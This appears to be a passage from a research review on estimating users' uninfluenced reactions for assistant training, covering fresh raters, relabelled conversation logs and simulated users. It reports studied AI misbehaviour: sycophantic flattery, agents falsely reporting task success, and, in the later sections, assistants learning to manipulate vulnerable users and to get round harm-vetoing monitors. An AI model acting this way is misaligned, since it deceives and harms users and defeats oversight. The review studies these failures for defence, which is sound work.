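Users also know things about their needs that do not appear in any transcript. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects outside ratings of agents that operate websites. In its experiment, GPT-5.6 played users with various backgrounds. Each simulated user received a full description of the desired outcome, then asked for help in its own words, often leaving out requirements. It then rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5.

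Two people rated 990 of the results on the same scale. They could read the dialogue, the agent's answer and the user's profile, but not the full description of what the user wanted. A separate copy of GPT-5.6 also rated the results. It could read the description, but was told to judge by what the user had said and who they were.

| Outside rater's exact agreement with | First person | Second person |
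|---|---|---|
| the simulated user | 37.5% | 37.3% |
| the outside model | 48.6% | 58.2% |

The two people came within one point of the simulated user's rating almost 80% of the time, but they agreed more with another outsider than with the user. The simulated user's ratings also followed actual success more closely than the outside model's did. On information-finding tasks, their correlation with the share of requirements met was 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the outside model. This is partly by design, because the user's hidden description was also the standard for success. Real users don't have such a checklist. The same model also played both the user and the outside judge.

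One simulated user asked for a simple dinner from a shop's two-for-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, but the user gave it 2 out of 5 and complained about the list of options. Someone counting the requirements met would have predicted a much higher score.

### A rater with nothing at stake

A crowd worker who approves a bad business plan loses nothing, while the user may lose their savings. This difference could push ratings either way, because the user has more reason than the rater to check the rent in the plan, but also more reason to want good news.

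Studies usually ask raters to put themselves in the user's place, as in the film study by Müller and colleagues and *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025). The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some idea of how well this works. Besides the live conversations about people's own conflicts, the researchers ran two read-only experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being someone in a written conflict, then read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done.

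| Effect of an endorsing reply, in points on a seven-point scale | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, varying the reply's tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Read-only, varying its stated source | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live conversation | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The people with a real conflict changed their views less, even though they had eight rounds of conversation and the readers saw only one reply. People may hold firmer views about their own lives than about lives they imagine. If so, raters who play the user would overestimate how much a reply changes the user's mind. The comparison is loose, though, because the conflicts shown to readers all came from an online forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. The live participants recalled fairly minor conflicts that resembled one of four examples, and some may have been in the right.

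### Manipulation in the reply itself

The read-only experiments also show that withholding the conversation cannot stop the reply itself from influencing raters. These readers had no earlier conversation with the assistant, yet one endorsing reply changed their judgment. In the first read-only experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that readers also rated the quality of endorsing replies 0.64 points higher than that of critical ones, compared with 0.46 points in the live experiment. Fresh raters of this kind would therefore reward sycophancy in the reply they are judging.

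Warning the raters might not help. In the read-only experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like and whether readers thought a person or an AI had written it. Neither significantly changed how right readers felt or how willing they were to make amends. Readers who saw the adviser as more objective were influenced more.

If a compliment in the reply charms a fresh rater, the rater's reaction may still be a good estimate of the counterfactual one, because an uninfluenced user may be charmed too. An assistant can therefore still gain approval by putting flattery in the reply that the rater sees. For example, suppose fresh raters approve 20% of bad replies without a compliment and 40% of those that begin with one. If β is 4, an assistant that can give only bad replies and begins half of them with a compliment before training would begin 69% of them that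 way afterward.

The same applies to false claims. Agents in the tests by Li and colleagues sometimes reported success after failing a task. Excluding cases where the user had asked the agent to stop early, simulated users believed that 55% of failed website actions were complete when the final reply misreported the outcome, compared with 41% when it was accurate. A fresh rater would be no better able to check the same reply unless the developer also showed them what happened later.

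Slow manipulation is harder still to see in a single reply. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and looked for ones that could give the user false beliefs. In most of the moderate or severe cases, this potential grew as the conversation went on. A rater who sees only the fortieth reply may find it a reasonable answer to the thirty-ninth message. Showing the rater the user's first message could help too. If the user first asked whether a neighbour seemed annoyed, and the reply discusses how the neighbour's surveillance works, the rater can see that something has gone wrong in between.

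### Whether outsiders notice what users miss

Users seem to miss some of these problems. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an automated classifier to look for the risk that the user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the assistant, or let it make decisions that depend on the user's own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a higher proportion of thumbs-ups than average.

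Approval was lower when users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral judgments and the conversation showed signs of harm. These users had often expressed regret. When users had adopted false beliefs, approval remained above average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

A classifier acting as an outside observer can therefore flag conversations that users like. But Sharma and colleagues point out that they have no data on how users would have rated other replies. They also found that many of the users at risk actively sought validation. Those users might have given a thumbs-up even without any earlier influence, because the assistant gave them the validation they wanted.

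Ordinary people are less dependable observers. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply as itself, as a friend and as a therapist to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Each reply was the first response to a post, so no earlier conversation could influence anyone. The researchers wanted to know whether raters notice *endorsement*, in which a reply accepts the user's view of what happened or who is to blame, or intensifies their emotions.

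Two annotators with clinical training rated 60 of the replies, and 94 members of the public rated these and 30 others. Although the lay raters had a list of behaviours to look for, a majority of them noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked (60%). They noticed 86% of the instances of comforting the user. With so few instances of endorsement, the true rate for that behaviour could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

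Their overall ratings showed no sign of the problem either. In the full set of nearly 9,000 replies, the friend accepted the user's account of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. But on a scale from 0 to 4, lay raters gave the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference that could easily be chance. Training on these ratings would do little or nothing to make a model accept users' accounts less often.

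The experts are an imperfect standard, since they agreed only moderately on endorsement (a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comforting). Endorsement can also be right when someone has treated the user badly. Two language models that used the same list of behaviours came fairly close to the experts' average rating of endorsement, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. A detailed question may therefore matter more than whether the judge is a person or a model.

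Without such a question, a model can be as indifferent as the lay raters. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies for how helpful, honest and harmless they are. It scored up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations that were likely to draw out risky answers. Picking the highest-scoring reply did not much change how common risky answers were, so the preference model did not reliably mark them down even though nobody had manipulated it.

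### Better judgment and the user's own reaction

A therapist who rejects an endorsing reply may be a better judge than the user, but the therapist's rating does not estimate how the user would have reacted without being manipulated. Huang's simulator had the same problem when it corrected its own character. Someone who writes an angry post about their sister may want agreement from the first message, in which case they would still give that reply a thumbs-up without any manipulation.

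Naveed and Fain's study of accuracy and approval illustrates the difference. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But people who discussed policy questions with the accuracy-first version rated it 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.52 points lower for trust than the ordinary version, on a five-point scale.

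An expert who cared only about accuracy would reverse that ranking, but an uninfluenced user might not. Since the versions changed people's opinions about equally often, the low ratings probably reflect preferences people already had. They may have disliked the accurate assistant's tone more than its disagreement, and the experiment could not separate the two. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate tests, and no outsiders rated the conversations, so the study does not show whether fresh raters would have preferred the accurate version.

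The question a developer asks raters therefore matters. Raters asked "Is this a good reply?" are being invited to use their own judgment, and an expert will usually answer best. If they are asked "Would the person who wrote this first message approve of the reply?", they have to predict the user's response. That prediction is closer to the counterfactual reaction, although nobody has yet compared raters' answers with those of users known to be uninfluenced.

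A gap between users and fresh raters is not a measure of manipulation, either, because it has several causes:

user's approval − fresh rater's approval = earlier influence + missing context + differences between the people

In the business plan example, flattered users approve the bad reply 65.5% of the time and sceptical fresh raters approve it 20% of the time, a gap of 45.5 points. Flattery accounts for only 39 of those points. The other 6.5 appear after a neutral opening too, because one user in ten would have been deferential anyway.

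A developer can measure this remainder with the randomised test described earlier, by comparing fresh raters with the users who heard a neutral opening. Adding the 6.5 points to the raters' 20% gives the correct 26.5%. The same correction would be wrong for the good reply, where the gap after a neutral opening is only 1.5 points (81.5% for users and 80% for raters). Fresh raters therefore need to be calibrated separately for each kind of reply, and the correction will be least certain for replies that depend heavily on what the user said earlier.

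## Rewriting logged conversations and relabelling the reaction

A relabelled conversation keeps the context that fresh raters lack, but the developer has to decide which parts of it to change and how to choose the new label.

### One conversation, three procedures

In an invented conversation, a user wants to open a café on a quiet street because the rent is low, and would not leave their job without six months' savings. The assistant first calls the plan brilliant, but also correctly points out that cafés depend on passing trade. The user answers, "You're right, it's brilliant! I'll take the place by the station and resign tomorrow. Can you check my budget?" The assistant approves the budget without noticing that the station rent exceeds the expected sales. The user thanks it and clicks thumbs-up.

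A developer who wants to know whether the user would have approved of the budget reply without the compliment could edit the log in three ways:

- **Deletion.** Find the suspect turn and remove the compliment, or replace the whole turn with something neutral. Keep all the later messages. Then have a person or a model read the edited conversation and label the budget reply.
- **Regeneration.** Replace the suspect turn and discard everything after it. Have a simulated user and an assistant write the rest, and use the simulated user's reaction as the label.
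- **Re-scoring.** Leave the text alone. Write down what the user wanted and believed before the assistant's first turn, and label the budget reply by that standard.

After deletion, the user still says "You're right, it's brilliant" in response to nothing and announces the resignation. After regeneration, a simulated user who heard only about passing trade may ask how to find a busier street instead of asking about the budget, and the logged reply would then no longer fit. Re-scoring rightly counts the user's wish for six months' savings against the budget reply, but it also counts their wish for a quiet street, which they gave up for a good reason.

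### Deletion leaves the influence in the user's messages

The user's second message is a recanting witness, because it contains both the facts that the reply needs and the effects of the compliment. Even a perfect labeller's labels can therefore reflect the compliment's influence.

In the business plan example, flattery makes 70% of users deferential, and a neutral opening makes 10% deferential. Suppose half of the deferential users write something gushing and sceptical users never do. The labeller was trained on real conversations with neutral openings, where its predictions are right on average. If a message is gushing, the labeller correctly identifies the user as deferential and predicts an 85% approval rate for the bad reply. Otherwise it predicts 23.4%, because a few of the users who don't gush are also deferential.

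The developer now deletes the compliment from the flattered conversations, but 35% of them still contain a gushing message. The bad reply therefore scores 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.65 × 0.234 = 0.45 on average, compared with 0.265 after a real neutral opening. Deleting the compliment removes only about half of the assistant's gain from flattery.

The developer could cut the gushing words as well. But the user also chose the station, and the log does not show how much of that choice was due to the advice about passing trade and how much to the excitement.

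Replacing a whole turn can remove too much. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece and replaced every assistant turn except the last with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but it rose by 0.22 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.13 on writing code. Among tasks marked simply right or wrong, the edit corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right answers wrong.

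These scores rate the assistant's work, not users' reactions, and Li and colleagues point out that the effects leave out how users would have adapted to different replies. Neutralising one turn at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly raised the score by 0.148 on average, but some of those conversations would probably have gone better on a second attempt anyway. To control for this, the researchers compared each edited version with a fresh run of the unedited one in 40 conversations with one of the models, and found that the edit itself raised the score by 0.085. A developer relabelling conversations should likewise have the labeller judge the unedited conversation, so that harsh or erratic labelling is not mistaken for an effect of the edit.

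The replacement turn can itself affect the rest of the conversation. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), Zhu, Du and colleagues took five long role-playing conversations, kept the user's messages and the plot, and rewrote the character's messages to be better or worse. Four models then continued each version, and their continuations scored about 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale after the improved history and 0.13 lower after the degraded one. Replacing a compliment with a dull turn could similarly lower the quality or the rating of what follows, and the developer might mistake this for the effect of removing flattery.

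### Regenerated turns belong to a simulator

Regeneration avoids inherited messages by writing new ones. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version built for the opposite purpose, to train agents to steer people better in counselling and charity appeals. One model read a finished conversation and suggested a better turn for the agent. A second model wrote the rest of the conversation, and a third gave the result a reward based on a few scored examples.

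Ordinary language models wrote users who were too agreeable, which made the new conversations look too successful, so Hong and colleagues trained the second model on conversations from the task itself. It still tended to write what an average user would say, so they trained another version on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards, to represent people who are hard to persuade. But some of those conversations may have failed because the agent was clumsy, in which case the "hard" user partly reflects the agent's mistakes.

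Coding sessions show why a developer cannot simply reuse the old messages. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with new coding agents and compared several simulated users. One of these, the earlier SWE-Together, sends the recorded messages when they seem to fit, but often none did when the new agent took a different path. In 96% of replays, SWE-Together let the agent carry on at some point where the real user had stepped in.

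Their own simulator first turns the recording into a list of things the user wanted. Each item has success criteria and, where relevant, the condition that prompted the request, such as a failed test. After each turn by the new agent, the simulator checks which conditions now hold and writes the next message accordingly. It let the agent carry on wrongly in only 5.6% of replays, but in 52% it asked for work that the real user had never requested.

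A recording does not show how the user would have answered a different agent, so Kim and colleagues tested whether the simulator at least responded in the right direction. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. They scored each replay by how much of the work the agent completed and how many messages the user had to send. The agent that avoided those actions did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23.

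The conditions in these lists could help remove influence. In the café conversation, the list might say that the user wants to resign *if* the assistant calls the plan brilliant. Resigning would then never come up in a replay with a neutral opening. But the model that writes the list has to identify the compliment as the cause of the decision. If it records "wants to resign" without a condition, the replay treats the influenced decision as a fact about the user. The method also assumes that the user accepted anything they did not object to, although flattery makes users less likely to object.

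Even with a good list, a language model still has to generate the reactions. One GPT-based simulator in Huang's study pushed back as often after an endorsement as after a challenge, so swapping one for the other in a log might hardly change the reaction it regenerates. *PRISM-X* also warns that simulated conversations may become less like human ones as they continue, and an earlier edit leaves more of the conversation to simulate.

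### Labels taken from a finished conversation

A developer who regenerates the user's turns must also avoid describing the user from the finished log. Tennenholtz and colleagues showed that such descriptions partly reflect what the assistant did. For example, a user may be labelled "easily frustrated" when useless answers caused the frustration, and a simulated user with this label will then be short-tempered even with an excellent assistant. Such a simulated user has *look-ahead bias*, meaning that even its first message depends on how the logged conversation ended.

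In their example of an assistant with two products to recommend, half of the logged customers bought something and got the label "buyer". An assistant that always recommends the better product would really succeed 80% of the time, but its simulated success rate stays at 50% because the labels fix who will buy before the assistant recommends anything.

The general formula is

simulated probability / true probability = average over labels of Π_t [ P(label | conversation before the assistant's turn t) / P(label | conversation including turn t) ]

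The left side is the probability of a particular conversation in simulation divided by its probability in reality. The probabilities on the right come from the logged conversations, and Π_t multiplies over all the assistant's turns. The chance that a customer will be labelled a buyer is 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after the assistant recommends the better product. The factor is therefore 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and 0.625 × 0.8 gives the simulated rate of 0.5. If the assistant's turns cannot change a label, as with the user's age, every factor is 1 and there is no bias.

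In the business plan example, suppose the logged assistant flatters half the time, and 40% of users end up deferential. A model labels these users "trusting". If a developer assigns this label to 40% of simulated users and it determines how they behave, the bad reply scores 0.46 after a neutral opening, when the correct score is 0.265. The bad reply also scores 0.46 after a flattering opening, so flattery at least doesn't raise its score.

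Relabelling is worse because each conversation keeps its own label. The label "trusting" applies to 70% of the flattered conversations and 10% of the neutral ones. The bad reply scores 0.655 in the flattered conversations and 0.265 in the neutral ones, so the full advantage of flattery returns even though the simulated user never sees the compliment.

### Controllability collapse

Tennenholtz and colleagues give each simulated conversation a weight to show how quickly such labels can fail with a new assistant. The weight is the true probability of the user's messages divided by their simulated probability. With a perfect simulator, every conversation would have a weight of 1. The weights always average 1, so their variance measures how badly the simulated mix of conversations matches the real one.

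Suppose users make request A or request B equally often. The logged assistant satisfies everyone who asks for A and half of those who ask for B, so two thirds of its satisfied users asked for A. A stricter new assistant satisfies 50% of those who ask for A and 10% of those who ask for B, so five sixths of its satisfied users asked for A. A simulator told to play a satisfied user still asks for A two thirds of the time. The weights are (5/6) / (2/3) = 1.25 for A and (1/6) / (1/3) = 0.5 for B, and their variance is 0.125. The simulator matches the logged conversations, so this variance comes from the different mix of requests among the new assistant's satisfied users.

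If every user turn adds at least η of variance in this way, then after T turns the total is at least

(1 + η)^T − 1

With η = 0.1, this bound is 0.6 after 5 turns, 1.6 after 10 and 5.7 after 20. By a standard approximation, a sample whose weights have variance v has an effective size of 1/(1 + v) times its actual size. A thousand simulated conversations of 20 turns would then give no more information than about 150 from a perfect simulator. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *controllability collapse*. The bound assumes that every turn adds variance. If the first few turns determine the label, the variance stops growing after them.

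They propose three remedies:

- **Use only traits fixed beforehand.** These could come from what the user reported before the conversation.
- **Build state labels only from the past.** The simulator updates the user's mood or goal turn by turn.
- **Tell the simulator about the assistant.** The simulator trains with the assistant's instructions in view, so it can learn that the same label means different things with different assistants.

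Labels built from the past solve the look-ahead problem but do not remove influence that has already happened. In the logged café conversation, such a label built after the second message would correctly describe the user as overconfident. The developer therefore has to build the labels along the edited conversation, starting from a description that predates the compliment.

### Results with the three remedies

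The researchers first tried simulators on WildChat.

| | User turns | Highly detailed requests | Refines the request step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Prompted with a summary of the whole conversation | 8.62 | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Trained on such summaries | 7.37 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| Trained on turn-by-turn states | 4.78 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

Simulated users given a summary kept talking until everything in it had happened, and they stated their requirements early. Telling the prompted version to keep to about four turns fixed the length, but 38% of its requests were still highly detailed. The simulator with turn-by-turn states produced conversations close to real ones in length. The states helped much less on the other two measures, and this simulator left 77% of tasks unresolved, compared with 85% for people, a larger error than either summary-based simulator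 made.

The second dataset contains the shoe-shopping conversations. The simulators trained on nine assistants and then talked to four new ones. Tennenholtz and colleagues measured the variation in total words per simulated user, as a rough proxy for the variance in the theorem, and divided it by the variation among people. For the simulator with whole-conversation labels, this ratio rose from 1.76 in two-turn conversations to 7.19 in those with six or more turns. With turn-by-turn states, the ratio for the longest conversations was 1.44, and adding the assistant's instructions lowered it to 1.07.

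A further test used a starting mood and a fixed rule for how quickly the user loses patience, both set before the conversation. The table shows the share of users who became frustrated with each new assistant.

| Assistant | People | Label "ends frustrated" | Rule for average patience | Rule for low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
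| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

With the label, all four assistants look about equally bad. With a rule, frustration depends on what the assistant does, and the version with average patience comes within five points of the result for real people each time. The researchers had no separate group of impatient people, so they could not check the last column. The equivalent for flattery would be a rule for how quickly a compliment raises this user's trust, and a developer would need data on real people to write it.

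### What earlier preferences leave out

Re-scoring requires a record of what the user wanted earlier, but not a rewritten conversation or a simulator that can continue one. Zhu and colleagues show how a developer might make such a record. Five people each rated about a thousand role-playing replies. For each person, a model compared replies they had liked and disliked and wrote a scoring guide, which the researchers then left unchanged. On conversations the model had not seen, scores based on these personal guides matched the person's own ratings better than scores based on a general guide. The scoring also used the person's next message, which a developer trying to exclude influence would have to leave out.

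Re-scoring with frozen preferences treats every change in the user as contamination, including what they have learned. People do seem to learn from some kinds of help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved board game puzzles with an assistant and then similar ones alone. Those whose assistant explained the position tended to do better alone, and those whose assistant supplied the next move tended to do worse. The correlations were weak (0.23 and −0.24) and do not prove that the explanations helped. If they did help, re-scoring by what the player knew at the start would give the assistant no credit.

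In the café conversation, suppose a user with the earlier preferences would approve a budget for the quiet street 70% of the time and one for the station 30% of the time, and that these rates would be reversed once the user understood passing trade. If β is 4 and the assistant initially writes each budget equally often, training on the earlier preferences would make it write the quiet-street budget 83% of the time after the user had asked about the station.

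Carroll and colleagues describe an alternative that lets preferences develop as they would have without the assistant:

reward = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ at time t | no influence) · R_θ(step t)

Here θ is one possible set of preferences and beliefs, and R_θ is how a user who held them would rate the step. The formula weights each rating by how likely the user would have been to hold those views by then if the assistant had done nothing. A user who would have learned the importance of passing trade from a friend therefore counts as knowing it, but one who would have learned it only from the assistant does not. To count that knowledge as well, the developer has to choose a default in which the assistant gives the advice without the compliment.

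Another of their criteria avoids choosing between the earlier and later user by allowing a way of behaving only if every version of the user would like it at least as much as doing nothing. A developer could imitate this by scoring a reply under both sets of preferences and using the lower score. The bad budget reply would then get a sceptical user's score, however impressed the flattered user was. But good advice that the earlier user would have resented would also score low.

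### Replies to drafts the user never saw

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to draft a reply, predict a simulated user's response and revise the draft if it expects a complaint. The user sees only the final draft. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user how it would have answered each discarded draft, and train the assistant to predict those answers.

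| | Conversation so far | Reply being judged |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded drafts | What really happened | One the user never saw |
| Counterfactual reaction | What would have happened without the influence | The real one |

The simulated user reads the whole real history, including any flattery, along with the earlier hidden drafts and the assistant's predictions. With the numbers from the business plan example, a perfect simulated user asked after flattery would approve a good draft 90.5% of the time and a bad one 65.5% of the time. These answers correctly show which draft the flattered user would prefer, but flattery still raises approval of the bad draft by the full 0.39. Using the answers as rewards would therefore remove none of the incentive to flatter. Zeng and colleagues use them only to teach prediction, and their reward measures success at the task and the user's effort.

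Their assistant solved 79.6% of the maths problems, compared with 74.1% for one trained without drafting and predicting. A version that kept the drafting routine but not the training in prediction reached 77.8%. After training, the predictions shared more words with the simulated user's answers, with overlap scores between 20 and 44 out of 100 depending on the task. No people took part, and the researchers call a study with human users the most important next step.

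A developer could use the same method inside a baseline conversation. Once a simulated user has read the neutral opening, it can judge ten drafts as easily as one, so each baseline conversation would yield many labels.

### The user's next message as a label

Most logs contain no thumbs-up, so a developer may have to infer the user's original reaction from their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined how well this works in WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people compare models. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of complaint, such as rephrasing the request.

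Two people who labelled the same messages as praise, complaint or neither agreed fairly well (kappa 0.74). GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback. Newer models may do better.

Even accurate labels would be hard to use. Praise was rare, so a developer would mostly have to treat the absence of a complaint as approval. The requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found examples of users praising a model for not refusing an inappropriate request, and some encouraging it to keep breaking its rules.

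Training that rewarded replies users praised and discouraged those they complained about improved one of two small models on both benchmarks, but made the other worse on the harder one. The researchers also had a stronger model rewrite the replies that users complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. Training on the rewrites that used the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons on short questions, but worse results in all four on longer, more complex ones.

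Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluation is partly at fault. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the user's complaint and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for the smaller model. These figures are uncertain because another model decided what counted as fixed, and its decisions on real conversations agreed only weakly with a person's (kappa of 0.24).

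Both studies suggest that a model relabelling a conversation can miss what bothered the user. Liu and colleagues found that a reward model preferred the original assistant's second attempt over the first in 58% of cases when it read the user's complaint, but in 25% when it read only the request. Leaving out the user's next message to keep out the influence therefore also removes information that only this user had, some of it personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside about half of the complaints because they would not apply to everyone, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Such complaints are noise for general training, but they are needed to estimate how this particular user would react.

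Flattery also suppresses complaints. The user with the café wrote "Amazing, thank you", and the log contains no sign of the objection they would have made without the flattery.

### No direct test with people

No published study appears to have edited a logged conversation, relabelled the reaction and compared the new label with the reactions of people who went through the edited version. Hong and colleagues used people to test their finished agent, but not to test the regenerated users it had learned from. Zhu and colleagues compared simulated messages with real ones, but only when both followed the real conversation history. A model that had to pick out the human message was wrong 56% of the time with simulators trained on one person's conversations, and 18% of the time with an ordinary prompted model.

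Kim and colleagues came closest when they used different agents to replay coding sessions that 16 people had provided, then asked each person about the replies their simulated self had written. Participants marked 49% of the replies "Sounds like me", 38% "Partly" and 13% "Not like me". Five found the simulated user wordier or more formal than themselves, and three said it kept insisting on something they would have dropped.

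They were judging whether the replies seemed plausible, which is easier than predicting what they would have written. This kind of check would also work poorly for flattery, because someone who still believes their café plan is brilliant can't reliably say how they would have judged the budget if nobody had called the plan brilliant.

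## Training assistants on substitute reactions

A stand-in that matched people well in every comparison could still fail once a developer trained an assistant on it. Comparisons use replies from existing assistants, but training changes the replies and favours those that the stand-in overrates.

### When a good measure becomes a bad reward

Meta's model for predicting hearts had this problem. Han and colleagues first used it to score ten versions of their chatbot that had not been trained directly to earn hearts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users left hearts in live tests. But when the team trained assistants on the scores, the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in the middle of a conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. In the logs, messages containing "bye" were twice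 as likely as average to get a heart. The ten earlier versions probably differed little in how often they said goodbye for no reason, so the correlation could not reveal this weakness.

An invented example shows how training can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose 49.5% of an assistant's replies are good and 49.5% are bad, and a stand-in approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, just as uninfluenced users would. In the remaining 1%, the assistant keeps insisting that the user's business plan is excellent. The stand-in approves all of these, but uninfluenced users would approve only 20%. The table applies the formula from Shapira and colleagues.

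| Strength of training (β) | Insistent replies | Stand-in's approval | Uninfluenced users' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1% | 51% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 76% | 73% |
| 20 | 52% | 90% | 49% |
| 40 | 98% | over 99% | 21% |

Before training, the stand-in's average is less than one percentage point too high, which a study with a few hundred people would probably miss. Moderate training improves the assistant, but stronger training makes it worse while the stand-in's approval keeps rising. The weakness in the example is plausible, because Moore and colleagues found that repetition alone changed a prompted model's beliefs more than arguments did.

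### Which errors grow with training

Stronger training does not make every error worse. The next table uses the flattery example again and assumes that the assistant initially shows the listed behaviour half the time. For leakage, it also assumes that the assistant can give only bad replies.

| Stand-in's error | Behaviour | Correct advantage in reward | Stand-in's advantage | Share at β = 4 | Share at β = 20 |
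|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too generous everywhere | Flattery | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Too polite about bad replies | Good replies | 0.55 | 0.20 | 69% | 98% |
| Half of flattery's influence leaks | Flattery | 0 | 0.195 | 69% | 98% |
| Slightly prefers bad replies | Bad replies | −0.55 | 0.05 | 55% | 73% |

The constant level error cancels out at any training strength. Training harder also compensates when the stand-in underestimates an effect but gets its direction right, so an assistant trained with the polite stand-in eventually learns to answer well. But stronger training worsens the errors caused by leakage and by effects estimated in the wrong direction. If a stand-in is both too polite and leaky, training harder to make up for the politeness makes the leakage problem worse.

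### Simulated users who reward manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what an assistant can learn from simulated approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Another model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, and language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

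After each round, the team took the top 1/16 of conversations by rating as good examples and the bottom 1/16 as bad ones. They trained the assistant on both groups, then repeated the process with the new version. An error that shifted every rating by the same amount would not change these groups, so it would have no effect here either.

| Situation | Rated replies | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
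| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to give in to a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| A user asks a politically slanted question | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

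The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy situation so that most users preferred honest advice and only a vulnerable minority still rewarded harmful replies. The assistant could read notes about each user, which hinted that the vulnerable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

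The assistant could also use less obvious clues. In one version, half the users were vulnerable and liked red, while the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to identify the vulnerable users by their favourite colour. In another version, nothing in the opening distinguished the two groups, so the assistant had to rely on how users responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

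This problem affects any stand-in that developers check only on average. Errors about one user in fifty barely change an average, but an assistant that can recognise those users can exploit the errors every time. Fresh raters have an advantage because, as Williams and colleagues point out, an assistant usually knows nothing about an outside annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

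### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy situation, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the assistant's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was solved. Without the safety data, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on these tests.

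They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tested versions with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and one that used vetoed replies as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking situation, vetoes stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but it learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

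In the therapy and political situations, the vetoes failed because the assistant still learned from borderline conversations, although GPT-4o-mini removed most of the clearly harmful ones. In the booking and advice situations, they failed because GPT-4o-mini often didn't recognise the manipulation. A developer who uses a second model to check a stand-in's reaction for signs of influence could have the same difficulty.

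The experiment used no real users, and some of its situations were deliberately artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful risk always enjoyed it. The researchers wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and we can't tell from their results how often it would. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase much.

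### What an uninfluenced user would have changed

These simulated users rated replies after reading everything the assistant had written to them. Any influence the assistant had on them therefore affected their ratings, so the ratings were not counterfactual reactions.

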